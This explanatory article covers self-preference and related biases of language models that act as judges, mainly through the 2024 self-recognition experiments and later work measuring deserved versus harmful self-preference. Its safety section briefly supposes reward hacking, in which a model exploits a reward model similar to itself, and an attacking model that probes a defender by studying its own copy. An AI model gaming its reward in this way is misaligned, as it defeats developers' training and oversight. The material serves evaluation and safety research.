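# Preferences and biases of language models as judges and extractors

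## How language models are used as judges and extractors, and what a preference means here

A large language model is trained to predict text one piece at a time, and this training also lets it read. Developers and researchers now use these models to grade other models' answers, rank applications, label data and report what documents contain. The models' verdicts tend to favour certain kinds of text, such as longer answers, whichever answer comes first, or text that the same model wrote. For several years researchers have tried to measure these preferences and distinguish them from correct judgements of quality.

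In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to judge summaries of news articles, drawing on 1,000 articles from each of two collections. The model received an article and two short summaries, one its own and the other by another model or a person, without being told who wrote them. It was asked "Can you tell me which summary you prefer?" and could answer only "1" or "2". A model may pick its own summary because that summary is better, or because of something unrelated to quality, such as familiar phrasing, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

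### Judges and extractors

A language model works as a judge when someone asks it to score, rank or choose between pieces of text. It works as an extractor when someone asks it to report what a text contains, such as a date, a label, a claim or the answer to a question, without rating the text's quality. A literature review can need both, since finding a study's sample size is extraction and deciding whether the study is sound enough to include is judging. Most of the disputes concern judges because there is often no fact to check their answers against, while an extractor's answer can usually be checked.

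Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, use judges for questions with no single right answer that a program could check for. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini receives the task, a reference solution and the answer to grade. It scores up to ten aspects of the answer, including the correctness of the result and the terminology. The prompt does not identify the person or model that wrote the answer.

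Training uses judges too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A program can score arithmetic or code, but a language model often scores essays. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model series from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the network in training also grades the answers and is itself trained to grade better. *SIGMA* (2026) likewise computes both of its rewards with the model acting as its own judge. It is hard to say how many current systems are trained on their own grades. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 to the systems whose makers report rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, but notes that the makers often document these practices only in part.

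Before a DeepSeek-V4 chatbot answers, the model can act as an extractor, labeling the user's request by subject, by whether it needs a web search, and by how authoritative its sources should be. The user never sees these labels, though they can affect which sources the answer draws on.

### Formats of judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the formats that most later work builds on. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This format detects small differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs per question and twelve make 66.

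Direct scoring avoids this growth because the judge marks each answer on its own. However, two close answers may get the same mark, and marks may shift when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as central to collecting preferences for training, and direct scores as suited to tasks that need an absolute mark, such as feedback on a student's work.

Either format can include a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with two answers each, shown in both orders, and GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. When GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and then saw its own solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of the misjudged problems when asked separately, so the answers it was judging had misled it.

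Rubric evaluation breaks the verdict into separate criteria, and the judge marks each as met or unmet. The final score is the share of criteria met, sometimes weighted. A criterion may be as plain as "no commas" or as loose as whether a medical reply has the right tone. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses both kinds. Its looser criteria come from HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants with 48,562 criteria across 5,000 cases. Some of these criteria are negative, so a response that meets them loses points. *SIGMA* calls the judge separately for each criterion and instructs it to ignore every other quality of the response.

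There are practical reasons to use yes-or-no verdicts. In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the developers first allowed a middle category, "partially satisfied", but found that judges agreed less on it, both with each other and with human experts. They then gave no reward for partial success. Two options also leave less room for order effects than a rubric with a list of possible scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour scores at certain positions in such a list.

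### Reading a confidence, and showing each pair twice

An answer of "1" or "2" alone does not show how close the decision was. Before a model outputs a word or digit, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can read the verdict from them. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.63 and "2" a probability of 0.27, with the remaining 0.10 on other continuations. Dividing the probability of "1" by the sum of the two gives 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, which is the judge's confidence in the first summary.

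Probabilities can also refine a direct score. Panickssery and colleagues asked for a mark from 1 to 5 and weighted each mark by its probability, so that 0.1 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.3 on "5" give a score of 4.2. To compare these scores with pairwise results, they divided the score of the model's own summary by the sum of its score and the rival's. If the rival gets 3.8, the result is 4.2 / 8.0 = 0.525. This formula keeps results close to 0.5 (even a 5 against a 1 gives only 0.83), so a result slightly above 0.5 does not mean the same here as in a pairwise comparison.

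These confidences don't reliably estimate how likely the judge is to be right. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities with the correct answers and found that the model was consistently overconfident as a judge, while human judges were underconfident. A probability of 0.9 is best read as a strong leaning. *SIGMA* doesn't use probabilities. Its judge reasons briefly, and only the final verdict counts.

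Judges also often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose that GPT-4 gives its own summary a preference score of 0.70 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Averaging treats the 0.30 difference as a 0.15 bonus for coming first and a 0.15 penalty for coming second, which cancel out. The average is 0.55, a slight preference for the judge's own text over the neutral 0.50.

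Other scoring methods give a different result for the same pair. GPT-4 chose summary "1" both times, so it chose its own text once and the rival's once. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins in both orders, so they would record a tie. Panickssery and colleagues, in a second analysis, marked such cases "ambiguous" and set them aside. The average keeps the small lean that the other two methods discard, but it cannot distinguish a judge that always answers "1" from one that rates the summaries equal. A judge that always answers "1" with full confidence scores 1.00 and then 0.00, which also averages to 0.50. A report of a neutral average should therefore include the share of reversed choices.

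Swapping the order of the answers does not always make a judge more accurate. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it raised one judge's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on the chat questions of MT-Bench, but lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on adversarial test pairs. Ties may explain the drop, since a tie cannot be the correct verdict when only one answer is right.

### From preference to bias

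A preference here is a stable tendency to choose one kind of thing or to rate it higher. It does not imply that the model feels or intends anything. Panickssery and colleagues call this the "prosaic" reading, under which a model can prefer its own text without being able to recognise it. Because the tendency must be stable, a result of 0.55 on one pair is not evidence of a preference, though an average of 0.55 over a thousand pairs probably is.

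A bias is a systematic difference, in a predictable direction, between a model's verdicts and the reference verdicts, which are the judgements the researcher treats as correct. Suppose a judge chooses its own summary in 55 of 100 pairs. If careful readers also choose that summary in 55, the judge has a preference, but the totals show no bias. If the readers choose it in 45, the judge overrates its own work by ten percentage points. The researcher needs the readers' verdicts to distinguish these cases. Even when the totals match, the judge and the readers may have chosen it in different pairs, with errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

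For rubrics Pombal and colleagues make the definition exact. They take only the criteria that a response really fails, and count how often the judge marks them as met. This is the judge's overestimation rate for the model that wrote the response. A high rate for the judge's own responses may just mean a lenient judge, so they divide it by the average rate for unrelated models:

ratio = (overestimation of the judge's own responses) / (average overestimation of unrelated models' responses)

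If a judge wrongly passes 30 of 100 failed criteria in its own responses and 20 of 100 in those of unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards its own responses and those of unrelated models.

### Where the reference verdict comes from

The most reliable reference is a test that a program can run. Pombal and colleagues used instructions that code can check, and 5,685 unit tests from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Such a test doesn't favour any style or author, but it covers only what someone managed to write as code, and no program can decide whether a reply to a frightened patient is tactful. The most reliable results about bias therefore come from a narrow range of tasks, and applying them to essays or medical advice requires further argument.

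People can judge almost anything, but they disagree. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues used 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students, and two raters picked the same winner in about 81% of cases when neither called a tie. With ties included, agreement was between 63% and 67%. GPT-4 agreed with the raters in 85% of the cases without ties, more often than they agreed with each other, so when GPT-4 and a rater disagree on a single case, it is unclear which is wrong. A model's reasoning can also influence people. When raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably noticed a real mistake and others had been swayed by persuasive writing, but we can't tell from these figures how many did each. Human verdicts are a better reference when the raters have not seen the model's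 verdict first.

Using other models as the reference is the cheapest option and the weakest. For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from five model families, and they note that this understates the bias they were looking for, because every family they tested has a vote in the reference. When the other four judges split evenly, the fifth judge's vote decides the reference, so that judge automatically agrees with it. A similar weakness appears in *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on a digital avatar agent for TaoLive. A panel of three models scores the finished system, and one of the three also wrote candidate training examples for it. That model's vote decides any yes-or-no item on which the other two disagree, although the report claims that requiring a two-of-three majority keeps it from deciding any item alone. The developers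 did check the panel against human labels before relying on it. *BenGER* also combines references, comparing its judge with several human graders on a subset of the answers and with five other models.

### Texts, outcomes and plain error

The summaries show a preference over texts, meaning that the judge favours one piece of writing over another. A preference over outcomes concerns states of the world. For example, a model might nearly always choose flood defences over a museum when asked, in many different wordings, which should receive a sum of money. This preference becomes a bias in judging if the model also gives grant applications for flood defences higher marks than equally strong applications for museums, but the preference alone doesn't make the model a good or bad judge of writing.

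A judge can be unreliable without favouring anyone, for example if it wrongly passes as many criteria as it wrongly fails. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on detailed criteria for research reports and coding tasks, and found substantial noise even among advanced models. Repetition helps to distinguish noise from bias. Scattered errors partly cancel when a judge votes several times, and majority voting brought steady but shrinking gains in that study. A preference for one author remains however many times the same judge votes.

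The suspicion that judges favour their own answers goes back to Zheng and colleagues, who called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology that *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still uses. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether the effect was real, and they saw no easy way to run a controlled test, because rewriting an answer in another model's style tends to change its quality.

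## The 2024 experiments on self-recognition and self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues tested self-preference by changing the judge rather than rewriting the answers. They trained models to recognize their own text more reliably, then checked whether the models' preference for that text grew too. They define self-recognition as telling one's own output from text by people or other models, so a model that picked out its summaries by their length would qualify.

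From the results they argued that models favour their own text because they recognise it. The argument has five parts:

1. Models favour their own summaries.
2. Models can recognise their own summaries.
3. Training a model to recognise its summaries better also strengthens its preference for them.
4. The training does not make the model write better summaries, so better writing cannot explain the stronger preference.
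5. Models trained on unrelated tasks show the same relation between recognition and preference, so a side effect of training cannot explain it either.

The paper came out in April 2024, and a revised version appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The main numbers are the same in both, but the revision adds a comparison with human readers and removes one caveat about the causal claim.

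### The summaries and the two questions

The two collections of news articles were XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. An XSUM summary is a single sentence, and the models had to keep theirs to 30 words. A CNN/DailyMail summary is three or four short highlights. Each article already had a human-written summary, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 each wrote another. Panickssery and colleagues then removed bullet points and openings such as "Here are some highlights", and made punctuation and initial capitals uniform, so that a model could not recognize its own summaries by the formatting alone.

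The recognition test uses almost the same prompt as the preference test. The model sees the article and two summaries, is told that it wrote some summaries and others wrote the rest, and answers "Can you tell me which summary you wrote?" with "1" or "2". Scoring is the same as in the preference test, so guessing gives 0.50. In a second version, the model sees one summary and answers yes or no when asked if it wrote it.

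The table shows some of the pairwise scores. "Untrained" means the model as its developer released it, and the other rows show GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

| Model and training | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN/DailyMail, recognition | CNN/DailyMail, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, untrained | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.912 |
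| GPT-3.5, untrained | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2, untrained | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition (XSUM) | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| GPT-3.5, length (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| GPT-3.5, vowel count (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| GPT-3.5, readability (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

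### Recognition before any training

In the headline result, GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. Its average confidences, 0.672 and 0.747, have a mean of about 0.71, so the 73.5% is probably the share of correct answers rather than an average of confidences. That share is about 74% if a pair on which GPT-4 gave two different answers counts as one right and one wrong.

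Panickssery and colleagues also claim that all three models beat 50%. GPT-3.5 did so on XSUM but not on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2's scores are so close to 50% that only a significance test could distinguish them from guessing. In the conference version's checklist, they acknowledge that they ran no such test because they were unsure whether the usual ones suit their scores.

All three models found human-written summaries the easiest to tell from their own. Llama 2 could distinguish only these from its own, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its summaries from GPT-4's. For the weaker models, "self-recognition" may therefore be largely an ability to tell machine writing from human writing. GPT-4 did better, but it found Llama 2's summaries no easier to rule out than GPT-3.5's. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less similar models to be easier to tell apart.

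When shown a single summary, the models mostly gave the same answer regardless of who had written it. Llama 2's average confidence that it was the author was between 0.715 and 0.730 for every source, including people. GPT-4 almost always answered that it was not the author, and its average confidence was at most 0.195, even for its own summaries. GPT-4 was still the only model that distinguished between sources to any useful degree.

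*Know Thyself?* (2025), which tested ten newer models, still calls it an open question whether language models can recognise their own outputs.

### Preference before any training

GPT-4 clearly favoured its own summaries, with scores of 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 favoured its own summaries on XSUM but those by humans and other models on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 showed almost no preference. The evidence that models favour their own summaries therefore comes mainly from GPT-4.

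The order of the summaries had a large effect. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases when the two summaries changed places, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These figures are averages over both collections and both questions. When choosing the better CNN/DailyMail summary, GPT-4 reversed its choice in only 9% of pairs, while Llama 2 did so in nearly all of them. Llama 2 was therefore choosing mostly by position when it scored 0.505.

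Every model preferred its own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. It is unknown whether the models' summaries were better than the human-written ones, because the human evaluation in the conference version compared only model-written summaries. For that evaluation, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 people in the United States with humanities degrees and collected three judgements on each of 300 pairs. The readers chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 in 57% of judgements, GPT-4 over Llama 2 in 63%, and GPT-3.5 over Llama 2 in 58%. Each percentage is based on 300 judgements, so the margin of error is at least five or six percentage points either way.

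The researchers conclude that GPT-4's preference is disproportionate to the quality of its writing. That seems plausible, but the readers' figures are only roughly comparable with 0.705 and 0.912. Those averages include pairs against human summaries, which the readers never saw, and they average confidence scores, while the readers' figures count choices.

Panickssery and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't rely on human readers. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 0.70 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.60 against GPT-4's. If the two judges agreed on quality, these scores would add up to 1. They add up to 1.30, so on at least some articles each model prefers its own summary, and they cannot both be right. Panickssery and colleagues report sums above 1 for every pair of models. This shows that the judges disagree in a self-favouring direction, but not which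 of them is wrong or by how much. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the summary experiments in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using other models' summaries as a control, and found no excess preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

### Training a model to recognise itself

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognized their own summaries. Each training example contained a pair of summaries and the correct answer to which one the model had written. They used 2, 10 or 500 examples from one collection of articles, and tested each model on 500 unseen articles from each collection.

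Training GPT-3.5 on 500 examples from CNN/DailyMail raised its recognition there from 0.481 to 0.959, and its preference for its own summaries from 0.431 to 0.970. The same training also raised its scores on the other collection, with recognition rising from 0.535 to 0.764 and preference from 0.582 to 0.787. The recognition and preference scores of all the tuned models lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other.

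The results for Llama 2 are much harder to use. The paper reports that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's scores after that training range from 0.454 to 0.793. Some of its figures also contradict each other. A version of Llama 2 trained always to answer "1" has a recognition score of 0.949 on CNN/DailyMail, but in a separate table it reverses its choice in 97.6% of the same pairs when the order is swapped. A model's average confidence in its own text can't exceed 0.75 on a reversed pair, so the overall score could be at most about 0.76. Several other Llama 2 scores also exceed the limit implied by their reversal rates. Unless the two tables come from different runs, one of them is wrong. The evidence for a linear relationship is therefore much more reliable for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2.

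Better writing does not seem to explain the stronger preference. If fine-tuning had improved a model's summaries, the model might recognize and prefer them because they were better. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues had the judges compare summaries from before and after fine-tuning. Some fine-tuned models wrote badly damaged text, in some cases just the characters "1" and "2". For the rest, the mean preference for the new summaries was 0.46, slightly below an even 0.5, and only 22% of the comparisons were above 0.51.

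They say this rules out reverse causation, but it rules out only one version. A model asked which summary it wrote could name the one it likes better, assuming that its own work is good. Its preference would then determine its recognition answers, and its recognition and preference scores would rise and fall together without any change in how well it writes.

### What the control models show

Fine-tuning can have side effects, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained control models on tasks unrelated to authorship. Some learned to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one that scored as more readable on a standard formula. Others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference as the models trained on recognition, and the researchers take this as support for their claim that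 self-recognition causes self-preference.

Two of these controls are almost certain to fall on the line, because averaging over both orders gives a score of 0.50 on both questions whether the answers are constant or random.

The length and vowel-count results also have a simpler explanation. The models may have kept answering the question they were trained on, since the prompts for all these tasks contain an article, two summaries and a request for "1" or "2", and differ only in the question. After being trained to choose the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, GPT-3.5 scored 0.169 on recognition and 0.188 on preference. It would get nearly the same low score on both tests if it kept choosing the longer summary and its own summaries were usually shorter.

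The same may have happened with recognition training. GPT-3.5's paired scores after this training were 0.896 and 0.898, 0.738 and 0.750, 0.764 and 0.787, and 0.959 and 0.970. Scores this close would appear if the model were still answering "which did you write?" when asked which it preferred, but they would also appear if recognition caused preference. The pairwise results can't separate the two explanations. The controls on the line do establish a correlation that holds across several kinds of training.

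The single-summary scores offer a better test, because the model gives each summary a mark from 1 to 5 and can't repeat a learned choice between two texts. When GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN/DailyMail and tested on XSUM, with its own summaries compared against human ones, recognition training raised its recognition score from 0.581 to 0.892 and its preference score from 0.528 to 0.658. No control raised preference as much, which is some of the best evidence in the paper for a causal link. But readability training raised preference to 0.623 while leaving recognition almost unchanged at 0.576. Preference can therefore rise substantially without a rise in recognition, and the linear relationship between the two doesn't hold in this format.

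In April 2024, Panickssery and colleagues raised a further difficulty with their own work. If a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to judge wordiness would improve its self-recognition and also strengthen its self-preference. A critic could call wordiness a confounder, a hidden common cause of both scores, but the researchers could reply that wordiness is just how this model recognises itself. They conceded that their controls give evidence for the causal claim "without fully validating it". They left this passage out of the conference version, but still said there that correlation alone doesn't prove the claim, and that proof would need tools for examining a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Such tools have since begun to appear. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery have raised and lowered self-recognition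 by directly changing a model's internal activity.

### Recognition and preference on single articles

Panickssery and colleagues argue that better self-recognition causes a model to show a stronger self-preference overall. They do not claim to have shown that a model prefers a particular summary because it recognises that summary as its own.

Self-recognition and self-preference are correlated across individual articles. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, the correlation between its confidence that a summary was its own and its confidence in preferring that summary was 0.41 on Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. This means that for about 70% of pairs of articles, GPT-3.5 preferred its own summary more strongly on the article where it was surer it had written the summary. The model had not yet been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning can't have created this correlation.

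GPT-4's results on CNN/DailyMail suggest otherwise. In 87.7% of pairs, it preferred its own summary regardless of the order in which the two were shown, but it identified the summary as its own in both orders in only 59.5%. So in at least 28% of pairs, it consistently preferred a summary that it did not consistently recognise. Recognition might still have played a part without appearing in the model's answers, but the simpler explanation is that GPT-4 preferred these summaries for qualities that had little to do with knowing who wrote them.

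### The swapped labels

In one experiment that needed no training, Panickssery and colleagues added a note after each summary naming its author, for example "(GPT-4's summary)", and asked the judge which summary it preferred. They gave the correct names in half of the tests and swapped them in the other half. If a judge relies on the named author, swapping the names should reverse its preference.

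On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preference of two of the models. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured the other summary when that one was labelled as its own. GPT-3.5's reversal was much weaker, from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's preference fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.89, and GPT-3.5 preferred the other summary under both labellings, at 0.46 with correct labels and 0.40 with swapped ones.

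GPT-4's self-preference was therefore strongest on CNN/DailyMail, where the stated author's name mattered least, so something in the summaries themselves must account for most of it. The XSUM reversal shows that a stated author can sway a verdict, but a model that is given the name doesn't need to recognise its own writing. The name may also suggest quality, since a reader who knew nothing else might reasonably expect GPT-4's summary to be better than Llama 2's.

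Swapping the labels barely changed Llama 2's scores, which were 0.82 and 0.83 on XSUM and 0.97 both times on CNN/DailyMail. Without labels, its scores had been close to 0.50. It is unclear why adding labels would raise the scores so much when swapping them had almost no effect.

### Contrary results and other limits

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed stronger self-recognition and self-preference than GPT-3.5 on news summaries, but they cite two 2023 studies that found the opposite on other tasks. Koo and colleagues tested language models for cognitive biases on question answering and found a weaker self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. In *Turing Mirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues asked models to recognise their own ten-sentence fables, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time. Which model recognises or favours itself more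 therefore appears to depend on the task. Panickssery and colleagues accept that only experiments on more kinds of text can settle this.

They also list the lack of a proper control for quality as a limitation, since the cases that matter for safety are those where a model's own text is no better than the alternative. Feng later co-wrote *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which argues that earlier studies could not tell whether self-preference is harmful because they relied on subjective tasks.

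They proposed testing individual texts directly by paraphrasing a model's summary until the model no longer recognises it as its own, then checking whether the preference disappears.

### The safety worries

Panickssery and colleagues were concerned with safety from the start. Their most immediate worry is that a benchmark will overrate models that resemble its judge. During training, the reward model, which scores the answers, may likewise overrate a model similar to itself. Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises answers according to written principles, carries the same risk. If a model then learns from its own feedback, each round of training could strengthen the bias. These worries depend only on self-preference, so they hold even if self-recognition plays no part in causing it.

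Two other concerns do depend on recognition. In the first, an attacker uses a language model against a system that another model protects. Normally the attacker can see only the defending model's replies. If the attacking model recognised the defender as a copy of itself, the attacker could look for weaknesses by studying its own copy in full. The second concern is reward hacking, where a model in training earns high scores without doing what its developers want. A model that recognised its reward model as similar to itself could ignore the written feedback and aim for whatever flawed idea of the goal the two share. The experiments with news summaries don't test either possibility, because in both the model would have to act on what it recognised, which goes well beyond picking its own summary out of two.

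As a precaution, they suggest disguising who wrote a text before a model judges it, and making this standard practice if self-preference proves as widespread as the bias towards answers in certain positions.

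## Separating deserved from undeserved self-preference

A judge that writes better answers than its rivals should often vote for its own, so a high rate of self-votes is hard to interpret without a reference verdict. Self-preference is deserved when the reference verdict also favours the judge's own text, and harmful when that text is worse or wrong according to the reference. Since 2025 several groups have tried to measure the two separately, and their methods differ mainly in the reference they use.

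### Questions with a checkable answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues chose tasks whose answers a program can check. They used the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and the short programming tasks in MBPP+, which come with test cases. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families acted as judges. Each compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie. If a judge's choices in the two orders contradicted each other, that also counted as a tie.

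The informative pairs are those in which exactly one of the two answers is correct. The researchers used these to calculate the legitimate ratio, the share of a judge's votes for its own answers that are correct. For Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest judges, it was 97.3% on MATH500, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+. They also counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the opponent's was right. Qwen2.5 72B did so in 86.2% of such cases on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 62.7% on MBPP+. They concluded that strong models mostly favour their own answers for good reason, but are more likely than weak models to favour them when they are wrong.

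The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose a judge always votes for its own answer without reading either one. If its answer is the correct one in 95% of the informative pairs, 95% of its votes for itself are correct. The legitimate ratio therefore rises with a model's skill at answering, even if it has no skill at judging. The same problem affects their finding that models which answer well also judge well (correlations between 0.71 and 0.90), because this judge would also be right 95% of the time.

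The harmful rate doesn't have this flaw, but for strong models it depends on very few cases. Qwen2.5 72B makes few mistakes on MATH500, and a weak opponent gets few of those problems right. Its harmful rate was 100% against five of the seven opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. The average of 86.2% gives all seven opponents equal weight, though some may have contributed only one or two problems.

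A high harmful rate can also have more than one cause. A model that calculates 17 × 23 as 381 will probably repeat the mistake when it acts as the judge, and so prefer "381" to the correct "391" no matter who wrote each answer. With checkable answers, we can establish that the judge was wrong to choose its own text, but not whether authorship affected the choice.

### Other models as the measure of quality

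Most text that judges grade has no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used the majority verdict of three models that were not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tested judges on 500 items each from AlpacaEval (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of German-to-English translations. Their DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the three outside models give those answers.

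One of their results shows why the subtraction matters. Qwen2.5 72B judged its own answers better than those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases. The outside models put Qwen's win rate at 54.5%, so by that reference Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points. Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0%, so a comparison of only Qwen's and Llama's judgments would make Qwen seem to favor its own answers slightly.

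The score has a simple mathematical basis. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and let b be a bonus that the judge gives its own text. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ), so:

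DBG score = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bonus can produce very different scores. With b = 0.4 and two equally good answers (δ = 0), the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.60. If the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3), it rises only from 0.953 to 0.968. DBG scores are therefore comparable between judges only when their contests are about equally close.

To check the outside models, the researchers asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by a large and a small Llama model. People preferred the large model in 63% of pairs and the outside models preferred it in 66%, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Two raters who chose independently at those rates would agree on about 54%. The DBG score depends on totals, where most of the disagreements cancelled out, so they affect it less than the 74% agreement might suggest. Still, the three-point gap between people and the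 outside models is larger than many of the scores the researchers report, such as 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.4 for Llama 3.1 70B.

They also found that larger models were less biased. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 when compared with Llama 3.1 70B. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad would score about as high. If the outside models gave the small model a win rate of 5% and the small model voted at random, it would give itself a win rate of 50%. Its DBG score would then be 45, even though it had no preference for its own text.

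### A regression on human scores

A regression can avoid this problem by estimating how closely each judge follows quality in the first place. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted one to scores from nine models, each acting both as a writer and as a judge. In simplified form, their equation is:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the text is the judge's own) + λ (if a relative of the judge wrote it) + error

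The leniency term accounts for a judge's tendency to score every model high or low. β measures how closely the judge follows human opinion, and γ is the self-bias, meaning the extra marks a judge gives its own text over equally good text from an unrelated model. In one simulated example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. A judge that scores at random would have β and γ close to zero, so the regression would not wrongly show it as biased.

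The data came from 596 prompts in question answering and summarisation. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 resulting texts on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a positive self-bias in the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two older Claude models, and a negative one in Llama 3 8B, especially on faithfulness. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so the biases were small in absolute terms. But a difference of 0.02 was enough to matter, because the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about that much.

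These estimates are sensitive to noise in the human scores. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was low, averaging 0.28, where 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this difference to skewed scores, since nearly everything got a high mark. If the human scores are noisy, the regression underestimates β, and γ includes some of the real difference in quality. Suppose the true β is 0.8 but noise halves the estimate to 0.4, and the judge's own texts really are better by 0.03. The regression then estimates a self-bias of (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.03 = 0.012, even if the judge has none. That is more than half of the 0.02 gap between two leading models.

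Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate the estimates, but the pattern held when they replaced the human scores with scores from other models, and when they controlled for length. The method also assumes that, apart from self-bias, judges have the same tastes as people. If a judge likes a certain tone more than people do, and also writes in that tone, the regression counts the difference as self-bias.

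### Splitting the bias into two parts

Roytburg and colleagues returned to comparisons with a right and a wrong choice. They define a judge's bias as the average probability it gives its own answers minus the share of pairs in which its answer really is better. They call that share accuracy, although it describes the judge's answers and not its verdicts. The bias then splits into two terms:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate − accuracy × (1 − deserved rate)

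The harmful rate is the average probability the judge assigns to its own answer when that answer is worse, which is credit the answer hasn't earned. The deserved rate is the same average when its answer is better, and one minus that rate is the credit the answer has earned but doesn't get.

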